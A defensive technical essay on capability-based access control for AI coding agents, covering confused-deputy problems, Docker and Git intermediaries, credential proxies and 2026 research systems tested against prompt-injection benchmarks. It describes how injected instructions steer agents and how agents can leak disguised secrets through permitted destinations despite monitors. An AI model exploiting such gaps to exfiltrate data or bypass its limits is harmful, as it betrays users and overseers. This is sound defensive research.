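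Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants its use. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and knowing the file's name wouldn't help. The compiler wouldn't have to check anything, and it couldn't mix up its two sources of access because each write would use a specific capability.

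Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that Unix can already give a program a file either by name or already open. When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell passes `cp` two file names. Since `cp` has to open whatever the user might name, it needs access to all of the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` needs only those two open files, although on an ordinary system it still runs with the rest of the user's access.

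A capability system gives programs no ambient authority, so they don't get access just from the account they run under. A program starts with only the references its creator gives it, and it can get more only from something that already has them. A program running under the developer's account couldn't contact the Docker daemon unless it had a reference to it.

A program can also attenuate its access, which means passing on a narrower form of it. For example, a program that can read and write a file can create a second object that accepts only read requests, and pass on a reference to that object.

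Taking access back is harder, because a capability keeps working once its holder has it. Miller and Shapiro describe a solution that David Redell published in 1974, called the Caretaker. Suppose a program called Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol:

1. Alice creates a caretaker and a revoker, two small objects that share a variable pointing to Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the revoker.
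3. The caretaker forwards Bob's messages to Carol.
4. When Alice wants to end the access, the revoker clears the variable, and the caretaker can no longer forward anything.

Miller and Shapiro say that researchers who argued that capability systems couldn't support revocation were looking only at permissions. Bob has permission to use the caretaker both before and after step 4, and only Bob's authority changes. The same oversight can mislead an audit, since a list of programs with permission to use Carol would include the caretaker but not Bob. The simple version of the pattern works only if Carol doesn't give Bob a direct reference to itself.

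#### When choosing a file grants access to it

On an ordinary desktop, an application can open any of the user's files, and its file dialog only helps the user pick a name. In a design called a powerbox, a trusted program outside the sandbox shows the dialog and gives the application access only to the file the user picks. Flatpak's file-chooser portal works in much the same way.

Choosing a file grants the agent access to it, so there is no separate permission prompt. This should help with approval fatigue, because the user has to choose a file anyway and has a reason to choose the right one.

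The design suits a word processor better than a coding agent, which may read hundreds of files to fix one bug. Picking a whole folder is more practical, and is roughly what people do with Claude Cowork. But the agent can then use everything in the folder, including any password someone has left there.

### Is a capability to Docker any safer?

If a developer's machine had no ambient authority and the developer gave an agent a capability to the Docker daemon, the agent could still take over the machine. Miller and Shapiro accept the general point, writing that capabilities provide "only unconditional, full, perpetual access" to the objects they designate.

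*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what agents can do with access they receive from other agents. With narrow grants, the system stopped all 45 attacks in one test. When the researchers added a single outside destination to the grants, as someone might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

One reply is that the capability model makes such a grant visible. On an ordinary machine, an agent may be able to use a daemon because nobody blocked access to its socket. In a capability system, someone has to give the agent a reference to the daemon, and software can list every reference the agent received. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes running a team of agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs that certain configurations enforce its access rules. A specification written before the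 system starts lists every capability that each agent and tool has at startup.

For a team of five agents and five tools, though, the report of that specification runs to 60,207 lines, so it is more useful to a checking program than to a person. A list of references also shows only that an agent can contact Docker, not what Docker will do for it. Someone still has to supply that knowledge, as they do in the table of deputies that a closure checker uses.

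The agent reaches a service only through its reference, so the developer can supply a reference to a different program that stands in for the deputy and accepts fewer requests. This doesn't require a new operating system. Miller and Shapiro note that a Unix program can listen on a socket and use its own access to pass on only certain requests. Magpie's Docker gateway does this.

### A test database without the Docker socket

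Suppose a project's tests need a fresh database, which the developer normally starts with Docker. The developer could write a small helper that runs outside the sandbox and holds the only connection to the Docker daemon. The agent can request a new test database, and the helper returns a reference that lets the agent use, reset or stop that database.

| | Docker socket | Helper |
| :- | :- | :- |
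| What the agent can request | Any container, with any host directory | A test database with fixed settings |
| Who chooses the image and settings | The agent | The helper's author |
| What a bad command could do | Take over the host | Damage test data or waste disk space |
| How access ends | Someone closes the socket, but containers may keep running | The helper stops the databases and their references stop working |

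The helper can use Docker, but it can't use the host's files for any request the agent can make. So the third premise of the argument about deputies is false, as it was for the clock service that only tells the time.

A careless interface could undo this. Suppose the agent needs to load sample data and the helper accepts a file name. Because the helper would open the file with the developer's access, the agent could get it to load a file that the sandbox hides, repeating Tymshare's mistake. It is safer for the agent to send the data or a file it has already opened. Similarly, if the agent could stop a database by name, it might stop one that belongs to another session, whereas the reference it received works only for its own database.

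The helper also can't do anything its author didn't plan for, such as building a new image. The developer may be tempted to add an operation that runs any image with any options, but that would restore most of the access the helper was meant to remove.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar approach to Git. The full program has so many options, settings and hooks that a model free to choose its arguments may be able to make it run other code. Agent libOS offers separate operations for tasks such as inspecting a repository, making local changes and using remote repositories that are already set up. It has no operation for changing Git's configuration or passing arbitrary arguments. In a test of the whole system on 33 tasks with scripted actions, Zhang found no unauthorized effects and no wrongly refused actions. But a narrow intermediary helps only if the agent can't reach the full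 service another way. Zhang warns that an agent that also has permission to run an interpreter can start the ordinary Git program with the user's full access.

### Credentials that an agent can use but not copy

A password or access token resembles a capability because whoever has it can use it. It is also easy to copy and often allows much more than one task requires. Two Anthropic products address these problems in different ways.

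Claude Code on the web runs each session in a cloud sandbox, and the user's GitHub token stays outside it. Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. According to Anthropic, the proxy verifies the credential and inspects the request, for example to make sure the agent pushes only to the session's assigned branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub. The proxy attenuates the token, which means the agent can use only those of the token's permissions that the proxy allows.

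In the local version of Claude Code, users can mask a credential so that sandboxed commands see only a placeholder and the network proxy inserts the real value. Anthropic says the placeholder changes each session, so a stolen copy should be useless elsewhere.

Masking doesn't narrow what the credential allows. If a GitHub token can delete a repository, a sandboxed command can use the masked token to delete it. Masking makes the token harder to steal, while the Git proxy also limits how it can be misused. A masked token should therefore still have as few rights as possible.

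How well masking works also depends on some details of the configuration:

- **Destinations.** Users can list the servers that may receive each credential. Without a list, the proxy inserts the real value into requests to every allowed domain, including servers that have no use for it.
- **Files.** Users can supply a pattern that picks out the secret part of a file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file readable. Anthropic recommends blocking the file if the pattern might miss a secret.
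- **macOS.** Claude Code blocks credential files on a Mac instead of masking them, so tools that log in with those files don't work in the sandbox.
- **Signed requests.** Amazon's cloud service uses a secret key to sign each request. The proxy has to sign the request again with the real key, which it can't do for streaming uploads and a few other kinds of request.

### Capability systems built for agents

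In 2026, researchers published several systems that apply these ideas to agents. Alhindi's seL4 system is the closest to a traditional capability system. In its running example, a team pays a company's suppliers. Each agent and tool runs in isolation, and the kernel blocks an agent from calling any tool it has no capability for. The banking tool has a separate connection for each function, so one agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both. The kernel also identifies the calling agent to the tool, and the agent can't change this information.

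Alhindi tested the approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material that agents read. Capabilities reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The kernel blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's own code. Someone must know the team's tools and connections in advance, because they can't change once the system starts. This works for an accounts office, but not for a developer who needs a new tool halfway through the day.

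#### Capabilities in a programming language

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short programs in a restricted form of Scala instead of calling tools directly. The compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it uses. A function whose type lists none is pure, meaning it can calculate a result but can't write files or send messages.

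The system, called TACIT, wraps secret data in a container that accepts only pure functions. The agent can process a secret, but the compiler rejects any program that would send it somewhere else. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the real text and the agent sees only a redacted version. A separate trusted model can summarize secret documents, and its summaries stay inside the container. The agent can also request a temporary capability, such as access to a directory for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that tries to use it afterward.

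The researchers ran 131 trials per model, with and without this protection. Most trials combined an ordinary task with a prompt injection, and 11 were direct or deceptive requests for secrets. With the protection, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in 1.5% of trials and MiniMax in 8.4%. The difference was largest for the direct and deceptive requests, where unprotected MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of 11.

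Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On a customer-service benchmark, three models did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a set of real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7%, compared with 43.3% normally. But the compiler can't check what an ordinary command does once it starts, which is a large gap for coding agents, since most of their work involves running commands. When an agent runs one, the guarantee is only as good as the list of permitted commands, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox as well.

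#### A short-lived token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) leaves the agent's tools as they are and puts a checkpoint in front of them. The agent declares a purpose for each call. If the policy allows the call, the agent gets a signed token for that action, resource and session. A token for sending money might last 30 seconds and work once.

AGENTCAP also tracks where important arguments came from. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill, and a malicious document may name the attacker's account as the recipient. AGENTCAP blocks the payment because the account appears only in untrusted text. It would allow the same payment if the user had named the account.

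| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

InjecAgent is another prompt injection benchmark. Without attacks, AGENTCAP reduced the share of tasks completed by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The results come from one run per setting, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defense, so a real attacker might succeed more often. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand, using descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. Some attacks still succeeded because a policy hadn't marked a field as untrusted or an argument as important.

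#### Access that ends with the task

When one agent passes work to another, DelegateGuard requires the second agent's grant to be narrower. A grant lists its holder, a purpose, the types of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many more times agents may pass it on. If *P* is the first agent's grant and *C* is the second's, DelegateGuard requires:

- data(*C*) ⊆ data(*P*)
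- operations(*C*) ⊆ operations(*P*)
- destinations(*C*) ⊆ destinations(*P*)
- depth(*C*) < depth(*P*)

The purpose of *C* must also fall within the purpose of *P*. Canceling a grant cancels every grant derived from it, so an agent that becomes active again after the user has canceled a task can't continue it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a simple list of allowed destinations. Each had three leaks across 26 attacks designed to test the system's limits. In ten further cases, an agent tried to act after cancellation or send the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list permitted them. Its advantage is therefore that it controls when agents may use a destination and what data they may send there.

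*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea within one coding task. An agent changing one file may briefly need to edit another. A system called PORTICO grants access to the second file for that step and removes it when, for example, the relevant tests pass. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to reuse such access, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten. Someone first has to write a contract specifying what the task may need and when each step ends.

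#### Checking the object instead of the name

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) addresses a problem much like Hardy's. A coding agent's safeguards often approve a name, such as a file path, and a later step uses that name to reach a different object from the one the approval was meant to cover. In Commey's system, ZTAC, the agent can reach files, programs and the network only through a broker outside its sandbox. The broker works out which object a request refers to, decides whether to allow it, and checks that it is still using the same object when it acts. Any program the broker starts runs in a sandbox based on the same policy. If a person approves a request, the approval covers only that object and works only once.

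ZTAC still accepts names from the agent, so it isn't a pure capability system. It applies the same principle by tying each decision to a particular object. Commey compared it with simpler designs on a Mac:

| Design | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 46 | 7 |
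| The same list plus a command sandbox | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review. The command sandbox in the third row imitates those in current products, which Commey didn't test. The results come from scripted requests on one small Python project, with no ordinary coding agent involved.

The three failed workflows were creating a virtual environment, building with a subprocess, and using a common shortcut to commit changes. These are routine tasks, so many developers would probably find the current version too restrictive. While building and testing ZTAC, Commey also found and fixed eight flaws in it, seven of them the kind of mismatch it was designed to prevent. These flaws show that checking names reliably is hard even for someone looking for the problem.

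### Leaks through permitted destinations

Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC sent a disguised secret to a server that the policy allowed. All three leaks in DelegateGuard's 26-attack test happened in a code-review task, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that systems of this type can't avoid such leaks. Their result covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the requester, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and history of the grant, but not on the content or amount of data. Suppose the monitor allows an agent to send a harmless message to a destination that an attacker can see. If the agent replaces the message with a secret and changes nothing else, the monitor has the same information as before, so it must allow the secret through, and the attacker can read it.

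Checking the content as well could close this gap, but this is hard to do without blocking legitimate work. In full workflows with no defense, 73% of attacks caused leaks. DelegateGuard reduced this to 20% and let every legitimate task finish. A monitor that blocked any outgoing message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but only 20% of legitimate tasks finished, because many had to send private data to someone entitled to see it.

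TACIT avoids some of these leaks because the agent can't remove the wrapper from secret data. But if the task is to publish something based on a secret, a person or a trusted program still has to decide what is safe to release. Commey suggests never giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out. This is sensible when the work can be divided, but a coding agent often needs private code and network access for the same task.

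Capabilities also don't make an agent's decisions correct. Alhindi notes that an agent with permission to approve invoices can approve a false one.

### The cost of changing existing software

The biggest obstacle is that existing software relies on ambient authority. Compilers, package managers and test tools are written to open files by name and start other programs. A system that removes this access has to provide a replacement for each use, or some tools will fail, as they did in ZTAC.

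Hardy warned in 1988 that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined more of their disadvantages than their advantages. Hardy's company built its operating system, KeyKOS, on capabilities from the start and found that its systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. Except for Alhindi's, the agent systems described here add a layer to an ordinary operating system. They have to block every route around that layer, or the agent can use the access the operating system already gives it.

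Someone also has to write and maintain the narrow intermediaries. TACIT's reusable code is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new area of work needs a few hundred more. ZTAC has 3,164 lines of code that users have to trust, not counting tests and dependencies. That much code is modest for a company that makes an agent for many customers, but a lot for a developer who wants to run one test. After a few years, an intermediary might also allow nearly as much as the original service, because each time it lacks an operation, adding a general one is easier than designing a narrow one. Linux kernel developers let CAP_SYS_ADMIN expand in much the same way.

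The evidence for these systems comes mostly from benchmarks, many of which use office or customer-service tasks and a fixed set of tools. None of the studies followed developers using a capability system for weeks on their own machines, with their usual tools and saved credentials. It is therefore unclear how often people would need exceptions, or whether they would give the agent full access to a service when an operation was missing.

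Companies that host agents are in the best position to use capabilities now, because they control the sandbox, the proxy and the credentials. Anthropic's Git proxy, for example, protects users without requiring them to write a policy. On a developer's laptop, replacing one service at a time is probably more realistic, starting with those that give full access, such as Docker. Agent makers could include these replacements in their products, so that the narrow version is as easy to turn on as the Docker socket.
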